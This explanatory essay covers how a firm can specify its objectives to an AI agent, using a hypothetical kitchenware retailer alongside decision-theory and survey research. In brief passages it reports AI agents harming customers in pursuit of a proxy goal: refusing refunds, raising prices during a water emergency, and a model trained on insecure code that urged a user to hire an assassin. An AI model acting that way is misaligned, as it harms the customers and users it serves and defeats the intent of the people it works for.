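# Specifying a firm's objectives for an AI decision maker

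## What a firm must tell an AI that decides for it

Objective specification is the task of telling a decision maker what to aim at. Firms have always had to do this with managers and contractors, and economists study it as part of the principal-agent problem, in which an agent makes decisions on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. In recent years the agent has sometimes been a computer program. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe AI agents as systems that take a general instruction, form a plan and carry it out on their own, including any transactions the plan requires. Their example, taken from the technologist Mustafa Suleyman, is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Whoever gives this instruction also cares about many things it leaves out, such as whether the agent cheats customers. The difficulty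 of stating them all is part of what AI researchers call the alignment problem.

In early May 2026, 19.8% of American firms were using AI in some business function, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was about 14% in retail trade and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that sales and marketing was the most common use, that sourcing was among the rarest, and that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to support tasks that people were already doing. Handing whole pricing or purchasing decisions to AI is therefore probably still unusual, although these surveys do not measure it directly.

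A hypothetical online retailer sells about two thousand kitchenware products. Its founder runs it with a finance director, a head of buying and a head of customer service. She buys access to an AI agent and authorizes it to reprice any product at any hour, place orders with suppliers, and grant or refuse refunds. She tells it to "increase profit".

### What the founder wants and what the agent pursues

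In principle, a utility function can describe what the founder wants from the business. It gives every outcome a number, so that if she would take outcome A over outcome B, then U(A) is greater than U(B). An outcome here means the whole state of the business at the end of some period, including profit. The function is a compact description of her preferences, not a rule she carries in her head. Its inputs, which some authors call attributes, are the features of an outcome that affect the number. For the founder they include the margin on each pan, the delivery time, how customers feel after a refused refund, whether old suppliers stay, and the morale of the people who answer the telephone. With n inputs, her utility is U(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), though she could not say how large n is.

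Whatever she gives the agent to convey all this is the specification. It may be a formula, a target, a written instruction or a set of example choices; hers is two words. The goal that the agent then actually pursues is the proxy objective. The two are worth keeping apart, because the same words can lead to several goals. "Increase profit" could mean this month's sales less this month's costs, or the profit of the whole year, or the profit on each order, and the agent has to settle on something. Suppose it settles on monthly profit. Any input that affects the founder's utility but does not appear in that figure is an omitted input. (Some omitted inputs come back into profit later, as when offended customers stop buying, which is one reason why firms find profit an attractive goal.)

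Suppose a lenient refund policy yields a monthly profit of $40,000, and a strict one, under which customers must send photographs and pay a restocking fee, yields $43,000. The agent maximizes monthly profit, so it adopts the strict policy. But the founder would give up $5,000 a month to avoid treating customers this way. Measured in dollars, her utility is 40,000 under the lenient policy and 43,000 − 5,000 = 38,000 under the strict one. The agent calculated correctly and followed its instructions, yet it raised the proxy objective by $3,000 and lowered her utility by $2,000.

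### Written goals and numerical rewards

The founder can type her goal in English because the agent runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Hadfield and Koh describe two common kinds of further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the model to choose outputs that earn higher predicted scores from human evaluators. In constitutional AI, they train it to choose outputs that better fit a set of principles the developer supplied. The retailer gives its instruction after this training, usually in a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives with each user message.

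The founder's two-word instruction is therefore never the AI's only guidance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models and end users carry different levels of authority. Where nobody has stated a preference, the model follows defaults. In agentic work, OpenAI expects it to fill in missing details while limiting side effects, for example by favouring reversible steps and keeping its actions in proportion to the goal. An agent trained this way ought to be reluctant to cancel a ten-year supply agreement to save a few dollars, even though the founder never mentioned supply agreements. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document. Anthropic has published a comparable text for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, in which it generally prefers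 trained judgement to strict rules because, it says, rules often fail to anticipate every situation.

A reinforcement learner in the classic sense has no sentence to interpret. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward over time. For the kitchenware shop, a designer might set the reward for week t at

r_t = sales_t − purchases_t − refunds_t

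and the learner would then search for the pricing and refund habits that make the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … as large as possible. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much less a later week counts than an earlier one. It looks like a technical setting, but it is also a statement about what the firm wants. With γ = 0.9, a dollar of profit 52 weeks away counts for less than half a cent today, and a learner with that setting has almost no reason to protect the shop's reputation for next year.

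A written instruction and a reward formula are both specifications, because each is a short description that the agent must use to rank an enormous number of outcomes. They differ in how they treat what the firm leaves out. An input with no term in the reward formula has a weight of exactly zero, so the learner considers it only insofar as it affects sales, purchases or refunds. When a written instruction omits a preference, the model substitutes one from its training. This is usually an improvement, but the substitute is a developer's guess about users and firms in general, and the founder may be unusual.

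OpenAI considers the objection that an intelligent enough model could work out the rest for itself. It grants that this has some force in fields such as mathematics, where success has an objective test. On ethics and values, it replies, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". It adds that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, and for the shop this second reply seems more important in practice. A capable model can guess that the founder does not want it to defraud anyone, because nearly all founders feel that way. It cannot guess that she would give up $5,000 a month over restocking fees, because that preference is particular to her and she has not recorded it anywhere.

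### Why the goal is hard to state

Hadfield and Koh argue that nobody can specify preferred choices over a very large set of options, for much the same reason that nobody can write a contract that provides for every contingency. In the founder's case, this problem has four parts.

Her inputs interact, meaning that the value of more of one depends on the level of another. Next-day delivery is worth a lot to the shop when the pan arrives intact but very little when it arrives dented. A low price on stand mixers brings in orders if the warehouse has mixers in stock, but complaints if it has none. She therefore cannot give the agent a fixed weight for each input, because the right weight on delivery speed, for example, changes with the quality of the packing.

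She also cannot write down everything she cares about, including things she would recognise at once if shown them. Arbital's *The steering problem*, an older essay on AI alignment, gives the example of a capable AI running an academic conference. The organisers' requirements are so complex and varied that stating exactly what makes a conference good looks time-consuming or impossible. Short errands can go wrong in the same way. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and ends up with a nonrefundable ticket and an extremely long layover. The traveller would have preferred to avoid the layover but did not rule it out.

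Other inputs are missing because the founder has never had reason to think about them. Suppose one town's water becomes unsafe and the authorities tell residents to boil it. Orders for kettles and stockpots jump, and the agent doubles the price for buyers in that town. The founder is horrified. Until the agent took over, the shop charged every customer the same price, so she had never stated a view on charging more in an emergency. An interview the week before would probably not have revealed one unless the interviewer had happened to ask. Fair pricing in an emergency was a dormant input, meaning an omitted input that had played no part in her thinking because nothing had yet made it vary or drawn attention to it.

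And the firm is several people. So far the founder has stood for all of them, but her colleagues want different things, and their wishes need not add up to any utility function at all. Say that she, the head of customer service and the finance director vote on three refund policies: lenient, standard and strict. The founder ranks them in that order. The head of customer service likes the standard policy best, because her staff know it, and puts the strict one next, because it brings in fewer claims than the lenient one. The finance director wants the strict policy, which is cheapest; failing that, he would take the lenient one, which the shop can at least advertise, over a standard policy that costs money and attracts nobody. By two votes to one, the group then prefers lenient to standard, standard to strict, and strict to lenient. A utility function for the group would need

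U(lenient) > U(standard) > U(strict) > U(lenient)

and no set of numbers can satisfy that. The Marquis de Condorcet described voting cycles of this kind in the eighteenth century. The three colleagues can escape by giving one of them the last word, or by adopting some rule other than majority vote, but somebody has to make that choice before the agent can have a consistent goal.

AI developers have addressed the related question of how a model should treat instructions from different parties. Anthropic wants Claude to give appropriate trust and weight to each of its principals, which are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. OpenAI's chain of command serves a similar purpose. Such arrangements help when a customer demands a refund that the shop's instructions forbid, but they help little when the finance director and the head of customer service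 disagree, because both instruct the agent on the shop's behalf.

### Misstated goals, disobedient agents and incapable ones

Suppose that refused refunds rise sharply in March and the shop receives many angry messages. The founder may have misstated her goal by asking for profit, which the agent raised by refusing claims. But the agent may also have refused them even though she told it to be generous, because its training gave it another aim, such as closing each case quickly. Or it may have misread the order dates and concluded that the claims came too late. Ellis and Huang likewise distinguish a principal's inability to articulate preferences from an agent whose preferences differ from the principal's, and from technical limits such as inaccurate inference or hallucination, which means confidently stating things that are false.

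These failures need different remedies. A fuller instruction would fix the misstated goal but would not help with an agent that disregards instructions. A more capable model would read the dates correctly, but if its goal were still misstated, it would probably just find the profitable refusals sooner. Arbital illustrates the limits of capability with an imaginary box that can run any algorithm in a single step. The box would equal a human at every precisely stated task, but it would still be unclear how to make it as useful as a well-motivated person, because "be as useful as possible" is not a precisely stated task.

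Ellis and Huang also have experimental evidence that people can misstate what they want to an agent that could act on a better statement. Their 267 subjects chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 new pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from a subject's earlier choices and 71% from the subject's written instructions. When the researchers had an AI system write the instructions instead, the model did about as well as it had with the earlier choices. So the model could use informative instructions, but the subjects had trouble writing them. A second model, GPT-5.4, gave similar results. However, the gap is only three percentage points, and the subjects were individuals facing lotteries with stated odds, which is a much simpler problem than running a shop. The experiment is good evidence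 that misstatement occurs as a separate failure, but we can infer little from it about how large that failure would be in a firm.

The distinction between a misstated goal and a disobedient agent is less clear than the March example suggests, because an agent's aims come from its training, and training has a specification too. Hadfield and Koh observe that because designers cannot specify rewards completely, they cannot be sure what the resulting agent is optimising. They cite a model that researchers had trained to write security flaws into code, and that afterwards also recommended, without anyone having asked for this, that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. A retailer who rented such a model would call it disobedient, while its developer might trace the same behaviour to a misstated training goal. The difference matters to the founder mainly because she can rewrite her own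 instruction but depends on the developer to fix a fault in the training.

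## How interacting inputs multiply what must be stated

Decision analysts have analyzed the interaction of inputs more fully than any other reason why the founder's goal is hard to state. Their multi-attribute utility theory explains how to build a utility function when several features of an outcome matter at once. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) shows how to ask a person a limited number of questions and work out the rest of her utility function from the answers. The number of questions depends mainly on which of her inputs are independent of one another.

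### Kinds of independence

*Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines a group of inputs as preferentially independent of the other inputs if a person ranks outcomes that differ only within the group in the same order, whatever the fixed levels of the others. The founder's prices are not preferentially independent of the other inputs. In an ordinary week she ranks a higher kettle price above a lower one because of the margin, but she reverses that ranking in a week when a town has to boil its water.

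Utility independence is the same condition applied to lotteries, which are options with uncertain results. Suppose a courier is equally likely to take one day or five, and the founder has to name a guaranteed delivery time that would be just as good. When the packing is good, she says three days. When it is poor, she says four, because a parcel that arrives both late and dented brings the angriest complaints. She prefers faster delivery in both cases, so delivery time may still be preferentially independent of packing, but it is not utility independent. Panchal's lecture slides *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, which follow Keeney and Raiffa's book, describe the same check for a fire department. An official names the guaranteed arrival time for the first ladder truck that is as good as an even chance of one minute or five. He answers once assuming the second truck takes six minutes, and again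 assuming it takes eight.

Additive independence is stricter still. It requires that the person care only about the probability of each input's levels, not about which levels occur together. The founder can test it by comparing two lotteries. In the first, delivery and packing are either both good or both bad, with equal probability. In the second, exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Delivery and packing each have a 50% chance of being good in both lotteries, so additive independence requires her to be indifferent between them. She prefers the first, because fast delivery of a dented pan is worth little.

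### Three formulas and their constants

Let the worst outcome have a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, and let u₁, u₂ and so on measure each input on its own scale from 0 to 1. If additive independence holds, the utility function is a weighted sum:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

The numbers k₁ to kₙ are scaling constants. If additive independence fails, but each single input is still utility independent of all the others, the function takes the multilinear form. For three inputs this is

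U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃

The multiplicative form lies between the two. It applies when every group of inputs, and not just every single input, is utility independent of the rest:

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

Here one extra number, k, governs all the interactions. If k is positive, the inputs are complements, so more of one makes the others more valuable. If k is negative, they are substitutes, and as k approaches zero the formula becomes the additive one. The person doesn't have to supply k, because it can be calculated from the other constants by setting every input to its best level and U to 1.

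The additive form has n constants, while the multilinear form has 2ⁿ − 1, one for every non-empty group of inputs.

| Inputs | Additive | Single inputs and pairs only | Multilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |

Each constant calls for a difficult judgement. To find the one for delivery speed, the founder imagines a shop with the best possible delivery and the worst possible level of everything else. She then considers a gamble that yields the best outcome on every input with probability p and the worst on every input otherwise, and she names the p at which she would as soon have the gamble as the imagined shop. That p is the constant. For a pair, she repeats the exercise with two inputs at their best and subtracts the constants she has already given. If speed alone gets 0.2, packing alone 0.2, and both together 0.7, the constant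 for the pair is 0.3. With twenty inputs she would have about a million such shops to imagine. At one a minute, eight hours a day and with no days off, this would take her nearly six years. (The constants add up to 1 in the additive and multilinear forms, so she could skip the last one.)

If single inputs are not even utility independent, she may have to value each outcome separately. With ten levels per input, three inputs give a thousand outcomes and ten inputs give ten billion.

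### What goes wrong with an additive objective

Suppose the founder cares about two features of order handling, accuracy a and speed b, each of which runs from 0 to 1. Her true utility is

U = 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.6ab

The last term is the interaction, which makes extra speed worth four times as much when accuracy is perfect as when it is zero. She tells the agent that accuracy and speed matter equally, and the agent adopts the proxy objective 0.5a + 0.5b.

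The agent can run the warehouse with perfect accuracy and very little speed, (1, 0.1), or with middling levels of both, (0.5, 0.5). It chooses the first because the proxy objective scores the first at 0.55 and the second at 0.50. But the founder prefers the second, since her true utility is 0.2 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.28 for the first and 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.35 for the second.

Different weights would not solve this, because her true utility also places (0.5, 0.5) above (0.1, 1), the fast, careless warehouse. Ranking the balanced warehouse above the slow one requires a weight on accuracy below 4/9, and ranking it above the careless one requires a weight above 5/9.

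The founder could still use a sum if she rescaled each input nonlinearly. Since 1 + 15U equals (1 + 3a)(1 + 3b), the sum log(1 + 3a) + log(1 + 3b) ranks all certain outcomes correctly. This works only when the agent knows what each choice will lead to. Suppose it must hire one of two warehouse contractors. The first has an even chance of being perfect at both accuracy and speed or hopeless at both. The second will be perfect at one and hopeless at the other, with an even chance of which. The founder's expected utility is 0.5 with the first contractor and 0.2 with the second, but every additive objective, whether or not its inputs are rescaled, rates them equally. Most decisions about stock, prices and suppliers have uncertain results, so the agent usually needs the interaction term.

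### Ways to state less

Of the forms that include interactions, the multiplicative form requires the least to be stated. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, shows that for a utility function with n inputs, n assumptions are enough to establish that it is either multiplicative or additive. Each assumption concerns only a trade-off between two inputs or a lottery over one, so a person can realistically check it.

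In 1972 a planning committee at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering consultancies, wrote down twelve objectives and gave each a fixed weight in an additive formula. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, criticises the committee for choosing the weights without considering how far each attribute could vary. The meaning of a weight on delivery time, for instance, depends on whether the worst case is three days or thirty. He also criticises the formula because it was unsuitable for policies with uncertain results and did not help in examining how the objectives overlapped. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the consultancies, cut the list to ten attributes and tested the independence conditions against Nair's preferences, which fit the multiplicative form. Nine questions about trade-offs between pairs of attributes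 and one about a gamble then fixed all ten constants, although Nair also had to answer several questions about each attribute separately.

In Nair's function k was close to −1, its lowest possible value, so the attributes were strong substitutes. (Keeney calls this complementarity, but economists usually use that word for the opposite case.) By the formula, improving any other attribute was worth only about a third as much when retained earnings were at their best as when they were at their worst. The committee explained that a firm with high earnings can take care of the rest later. This depended on the period, and Nair's probability for retained earnings fell from 0.75 to 0.67 when he considered three years instead of one. His colleagues did the same exercise, which led to only minor changes. The case is good evidence that executives can state a function with interactions over ten inputs.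 It is much weaker evidence about delegation, because the firm used the function to help its officers discuss policy and, Keeney notes, the board would not "blindly make decisions" with it.

The multiplicative form fails when some inputs are complements and others are substitutes, because a single k cannot be both positive and negative. Speed and packing are complements for the kitchenware shop, while a telephone line and an online chat service are probably substitutes.

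Grouping the inputs deals with some of these cases. In the fire department example that Panchal takes from Keeney and Raiffa, the inputs are the arrival times of three engines and two ladder trucks. A multilinear function of five inputs has 31 constants. If the engines as a group and the ladders as a group are utility independent of each other, the analyst can build one function for the engines (7 constants), one for the ladders (3) and one that combines the two (3), for a total of 13. Twenty inputs in four groups of five would need 139 constants instead of over a million. Checking the groups can also be quick. Keeney proves that if two overlapping groups are each utility independent of everything else, so are their overlap, their union and the parts they do not share. If speed and packing pass the test as one group, and packing and refunds pass as another, the founder gets five more results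 without further tests.

Grouping fails when something outside a group changes the trade-offs within it. At Woodward-Clyde, Keeney and Nair considered splitting base pay into separate attributes for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate. They found that the amount of retained earnings worth giving up for a rise to the candidates depended on the rises other staff had received, because the firm cared about fairness among them. They kept pay as one attribute and relied on committee members to keep fairness in mind. A program that maximises the formula could not make this adjustment, because the formula leaves the interaction out.

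Generalised additive independence, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed, allows the groups to overlap. The shop's function might be

U = u₁(speed, packing) + u₂(packing, refunds) + u₃(price, stock)

so that packing interacts with two other inputs while speed and stock never have to be considered together. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, say that the model's great generality makes it hard to apply. They therefore study the case in which inputs interact only in pairs, and show that the difficulty of optimising such a function then grows with the square of the number of inputs and no longer exponentially.

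But the overlaps make the questions harder to ask. Adding any function of packing to u₁ and subtracting it from u₂ leaves U unchanged. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) points out that the same utility function therefore splits into parts in infinitely many ways, so a question about one part, such as how much packing contributes to delivery, has no single correct answer. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) addresses this with a standard way to write the function that gives every parameter a definite meaning. The firm must still know which inputs belong together before the questions begin.

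Considering only pairs can also leave out the most important interaction. Suppose a customer orders a casserole dish as a wedding present. The order has value only if the right dish arrives, unbroken, before the wedding. If a, b and c represent these three conditions, then U = abc. An interviewer who asked about every input and every pair would record six constants, all zero, and miss the only nonzero constant, the one on abc.

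The simplest way to reduce what must be stated is to assume that most interactions are too small to matter. This is often reasonable. At Woodward-Clyde, base pay and incentive pay overlapped in purpose, so one of the independence conditions did not hold exactly, but after considerable checking Keeney and his colleagues treated it as a fair approximation. Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) had already discussed using the theory when its assumptions do not quite hold. But small interactions can add up. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and if each pair had a constant of only 0.002, together they would account for 0.38 of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. An interaction may also be small over the range that a firm has experienced and large outside it. Nair accepted the independence conditions only for stated ranges of the ten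 attributes, and nothing in the formula keeps an agent inside such ranges.

### Many inputs, each slightly wrong

So far the founder has given exact answers. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, considers what happens when a description covers many attributes and contains a small error in each. Her main example is a dating platform where AI clones, programs that imitate particular people, meet to test which of those people are compatible.

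In Liang's model a person is a point with k coordinates, one for each attribute. The person searching is at the centre of a ball of radius 1 with candidates spread evenly throughout it, and she wants the candidate nearest to her. She can either meet m people and choose the nearest, or use the platform, which compares her clone with the clones of n candidates and picks the closest. Each clone is the person's true position plus random error in every coordinate.

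Liang proves that some finite number of meetings in person beats the platform, however many candidates it has. An unlimited search can find a clone identical to the searcher's own, but the person it represents will usually be some distance from the searcher, because the errors hid a real difference. With one attribute and errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, seventeen meetings are enough. Her main theorem is that two meetings are enough when the number of attributes, k, is sufficiently large. The average distance to a randomly chosen person is k/(k+1). Meeting two people and choosing the nearer reduces this by k/((2k+1)(k+1)), or roughly 1/(2k). The platform also improves on a random choice, but its improvement shrinks faster than 1/k as k grows, so it eventually becomes smaller than the improvement from a second meeting. In a simulation with an error variance of 0.05 and 10,000 candidates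 on the platform, two meetings were better from about 150 attributes upwards.

Both gains compared in the theorem are very small. With 150 attributes, the average distance is 0.993 for a random person and 0.990 for the nearer of two people. Someone who meets two people does better than someone who uses the platform, but neither finds a good match.

Liang suggests that the model also covers other cases where both the goal and the options are hard to specify, such as a family describing its ideal home to an AI system. The founder's search for a supplier fits this description fairly well. As in the model, if the agent has a slightly wrong idea of what she wants, showing it more suppliers will help only up to a point. Many small errors would cause problems for an agent even if its principal's utility were perfectly additive, with no interactions between attributes, because ranking people by distance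 is the same as ranking them by a sum of squared differences, one for each attribute.

The claim that two meetings are enough carries over less well. Liang treats all attributes as equally important and leaves unequal weights and nonlinear preferences to later work. She also accepts that the result may not apply if a few attributes matter most or if the others can be predicted from them, which seems likely for many business decisions. The model fixes the size of the errors, whereas the founder can correct her agent after seeing what it picks. Liang shows that, for any given number of attributes, the platform's match becomes perfect as the errors shrink to zero. The model also assumes that a person judges everyone she meets without error. The founder can visit two suppliers, but she cannot reprice two thousand products herself every hour. Liang's result gives the founder a reason to choose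 a long-term supplier herself, but little guidance on whether to hand over routine pricing.

### Options that no single scale can rank

We have assumed so far that the founder has a utility function, even if stating it would take her years. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that for some choices no such function exists. Goodman (2021) defends Chang's argument and applies it to AI in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*.

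Suppose the founder is choosing between an old supplier, who has been loyal to the shop, and a new one with better pans. Neither seems better overall. If they were equally good, a discount of $100 a year from the old supplier should make him the better choice, but she finds that it makes no difference. The old supplier is therefore neither better than the new one, nor worse, nor equally good. Chang describes such options as being on a par, and considers them comparable because people can choose rationally between them. A utility function cannot represent parity, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Goodman concludes that an objective function cannot always represent what people value, and that in such cases a person has to commit to one of the options.

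The most natural reply is that the founder doesn't know her own utility function well enough. Perhaps the new supplier is $300 a year better for her, but she can judge such differences only to within $2,000. A $100 discount would then leave her still undecided, even though one supplier was better all along. Chang answers with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet in which only the taste matters. Someone who has tried both knows how each tastes to her, so she seems to have nothing left to learn, yet adding whipped cream to the pie need not settle her choice. This answer is less convincing than it looks, because a person can know both tastes well and still be a poor judge of which she enjoys slightly more. The reply from ignorance is stronger for suppliers, since the founder is also unsure what each of them will do.

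Even if Chang is right, the founder can still give her agent a range for the value of the old supplier's loyalty, such as $2,000 to $8,000 a year, without committing to an exact figure. If the new supplier would save her $5,000, switching is better at the low end of the range and worse at the high end, and adding or subtracting $100 doesn't change that, as in Chang's cases. The agent can switch suppliers when the saving is above $8,000, stay when it is below $2,000, and ask the founder about anything in between.

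## How much of what they want people can put into words

Multi-attribute utility theory starts from a list of inputs. Woodward-Clyde's planning committee had written down its objectives before Keeney and Nair tested how those objectives combined. The founder of the kitchenware shop would also need a list before anyone could ask her about constants, and any input she left out would get no constant. Researchers have measured how complete such lists are and, more recently, how well people convey their preferences to an AI agent.

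### Objectives that people leave off their lists

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked 84 full-time MBA students to imagine that they had not yet chosen a business school and to write down every objective that mattered to the choice. An objective is roughly an input plus the direction the person wants it to move, such as a higher salary. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of 28. The researchers had compiled this list by brainstorming and talking to earlier students. Finally, the students matched the objectives they had ticked to the ones they had written. Ticked objectives with a match counted as self-generated, and the rest as recognised.

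The 62 students who filled in the forms correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, having written down 6.0 themselves and recognised the other 7.6. They also ranked their ten most important objectives. When writing down their own objectives, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

The 71% makes students' recall look worse than it was, because each student had five chances to miss something. On average, students missed 1.4 of their top five, or 28%, compared with 56% of everything they ticked. They remembered what mattered most to them better than the rest, but still forgot a good deal of it.

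Lack of effort does not seem to explain why the students left out so many objectives. In the third study by Bond and colleagues, 28 first-year students who were still looking for a summer internship had a week to think, a reminder during the week and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they ticked 14.8 objectives from a list of 29 but had come up with only 6.8 of them, about the same share as the students who had spent a few minutes on the task. Bond and colleagues also found a slightly positive correlation (0.18, not statistically significant) between the number of objectives students wrote down and the number they recognised, whereas a lack of effort should have meant that those who wrote the fewest recognised the most. This is a weak test, since people who have many objectives will probably both write down more and recognise more.

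In the first study, students ranked their objectives immediately after seeing which ones they had forgotten, so pride could have led them to favour the ones they had thought of themselves. In the second study, Bond and colleagues therefore had 70 students on a weekend executive programme pick a top ten and rank it by e-mail a week later. On average, these students had missed 7.7 of the 14.3 objectives they ticked. Thirty-five per cent had missed their most important objective, and 79% at least one of their top five. Within the top ten, the objectives they had missed had an average rank of 5.8, and those they had thought of themselves 5.1.

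If anything, the students matched too generously. One matched an enjoyable environment to making good networking contacts, and Bond and colleagues think such matches made the students' own lists look more complete than they were.

However, some of the omissions are less serious than they look from the counts, because many objectives are only means to others. The researchers did not separate these from objectives that people value for their own sake. If the founder tells her agent she wants customers to come back, a capable agent can work out that quick replies to their e-mails help, so she has partly covered that objective too. But she hasn't covered her loyalty to old suppliers, which she values for its own sake.

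Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people choose worse after leaving objectives off a list. A student who forgets to write down "near my family" will probably remember it when an offer arrives from the other end of the country. An AI agent that chooses from the written list can't recall the missing objective, so an incomplete list probably does more harm when a decision is delegated to it than in the decisions Bond and colleagues studied.

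### Twelve executives at a software company

A company's objectives are arguably harder to list than reasons for choosing a school. In the mid-1990s, the disk-drive maker Seagate Technology needed to form one company, Seagate Software, from about a dozen software firms it had bought. Keeney interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, including Seagate's chairman and several former owners of the firms. He let them talk freely, then asked what the company should aim to do for particular groups, such as customers. Each executive later received a written version of their objectives and could add to it.

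Keeney combined the answers into 39 specific objectives under eight headings. The executives had named an average of 14 of them, or 36%, with individual totals ranging from 8 to 23. Only seven of the twelve executives mentioned significant profits, six mentioned shareholder value, and one mentioned being a good corporate citizen.

The 36% probably exaggerates how much each executive forgot. The executives agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted but, unlike the students, did not tick objectives one by one. An executive who cared about only 25 of the 39 objectives would have had little reason to object to the others, and 14 would be more than half of those 25. The five who did not mention profits presumably took them for granted. The average executive also listed something under five of the eight headings, so most of them covered the broad areas better than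 the details.

Even so, these were well-informed people with a professional interviewer and a chance to revise, which is more help than the founder had when she typed two words. Leaving out objectives also removes a larger share of the interactions between them than of the objectives themselves. 39 objectives form 741 pairs. Someone who names 14 objectives has named both members of only 91 pairs, or 12%, so an agent working from that list cannot take the other 650 into account.

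### Whether the master list creates what people tick

Another possible explanation for these results is that students got some of their objectives from the master list itself. A student who sees "alumni support" on the list may tick it because it sounds sensible, even though it has never influenced her.

Bond and colleagues have some evidence from the internship study against the idea that the master list put objectives into the students' heads. About five days after the students had ticked and matched their objectives, they rated the importance of each from 1 to 9. The researchers had added one objective, the chance to mentor other employees, that was on neither the master list nor any student's own list. It received an average rating of 2.9, compared with 6.8 for the recognised objectives and 7.4 for the self-generated ones. So the students did not rate everything the researchers showed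 them as important. But they had picked out the recognised objectives themselves and had never picked mentoring, so we would expect a gap even if the recognised objectives had come from the master list. And since mentoring was not on that list, we cannot know from this study how many students would have ticked it there.

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), a follow-up, provides better evidence because participants got a second chance to add objectives before they saw any master list. In one study, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then saw five broad headings, such as personal objectives after graduating, and wrote down anything they had missed. They added 4.5 objectives on average. A week later, those who had added any rated the additions at 7.3 and their original objectives at 7.7. The headings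 may have helped the students remember, but they had to supply the objectives themselves.

The same study gives rough limits on how much people forget. On average, the students ticked 21.9 objectives on the master list. They matched 9.6 of these to their first attempt and another 2.9 to the additions. The other 9.4 came up only when they read the list. If the students ticked all 9.4 only because the list suggested them, they had 12.5 genuine objectives and at first missed 2.9, or 23%. If all 9.4 were genuine, they at first missed 12.3 of 21.9, or 56%. The true share is probably in between, and even 23% would be a problem for a firm that delegates.

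In a larger study of 295 MBA students, objectives that participants added later received almost the same average rating as their first ones, 7.23 against 7.28. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these students had just read in their instructions that the objectives people forget are as important to them as the ones they list.

For delegation, it may not matter much whether a list reveals objectives the founder already had or gives her new ones. If she adopts an objective when she reads it and still endorses it a week later, she would presumably want her agent to respect it. But then whoever writes the list, such as a software vendor that offers customers a checklist of business goals, has some influence over what the agent pursues.

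### Narrow thinking, shallow thinking and prompts that help

Bond and colleagues first asked people why they miss objectives. Students listed their objectives for choosing a poster for their room, saw a list of 36, and then explained their omissions. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about 49% said in various ways that they had focused too narrowly on a few aspects of the choice. Another 36% said they had thought too little, and only 6% said they couldn't put their objectives into words. People's accounts of their own thinking are not very reliable, but if these are roughly right, people have more trouble thinking of their objectives than putting them into words.

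The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their 2008 data. They sorted the master list into four categories and ranked each student's categories by the number of self-generated objectives in each. They then compared these numbers with those expected if the student had recalled objectives at the same rate in every category. The 62 students in the first study averaged 2.60 objectives in their best category, compared with an expected 1.84, and 0.58 in their worst, compared with an expected 1.36. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because ranking categories by their results produces such a gap by chance alone. If you drop six coins at random into four boxes, the fullest box will always hold at least two, although the average is 1.5.

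An experiment with examples provides somewhat better evidence. Bond and colleagues asked 158 MBA students to list their objectives in choosing a school. One group got blank lines, another got five headings, and the third got four examples, all about reputation or teaching quality. When the students later saw the master list, those given examples recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 in each of the other groups. Part of the difference may come from the matching step, if students did not count the supplied examples as their own. Psychologists have found a similar effect in memory experiments, where seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Students given headings wrote 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those given blank lines, but they missed just as many, so they had mostly described the same concerns in more detail.

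The study of 295 students compared six ways of asking people to list more objectives. Each student first listed objectives for an internship, 6.4 on average, and then received one of the six requests. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
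| Review your list and add any you missed (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |
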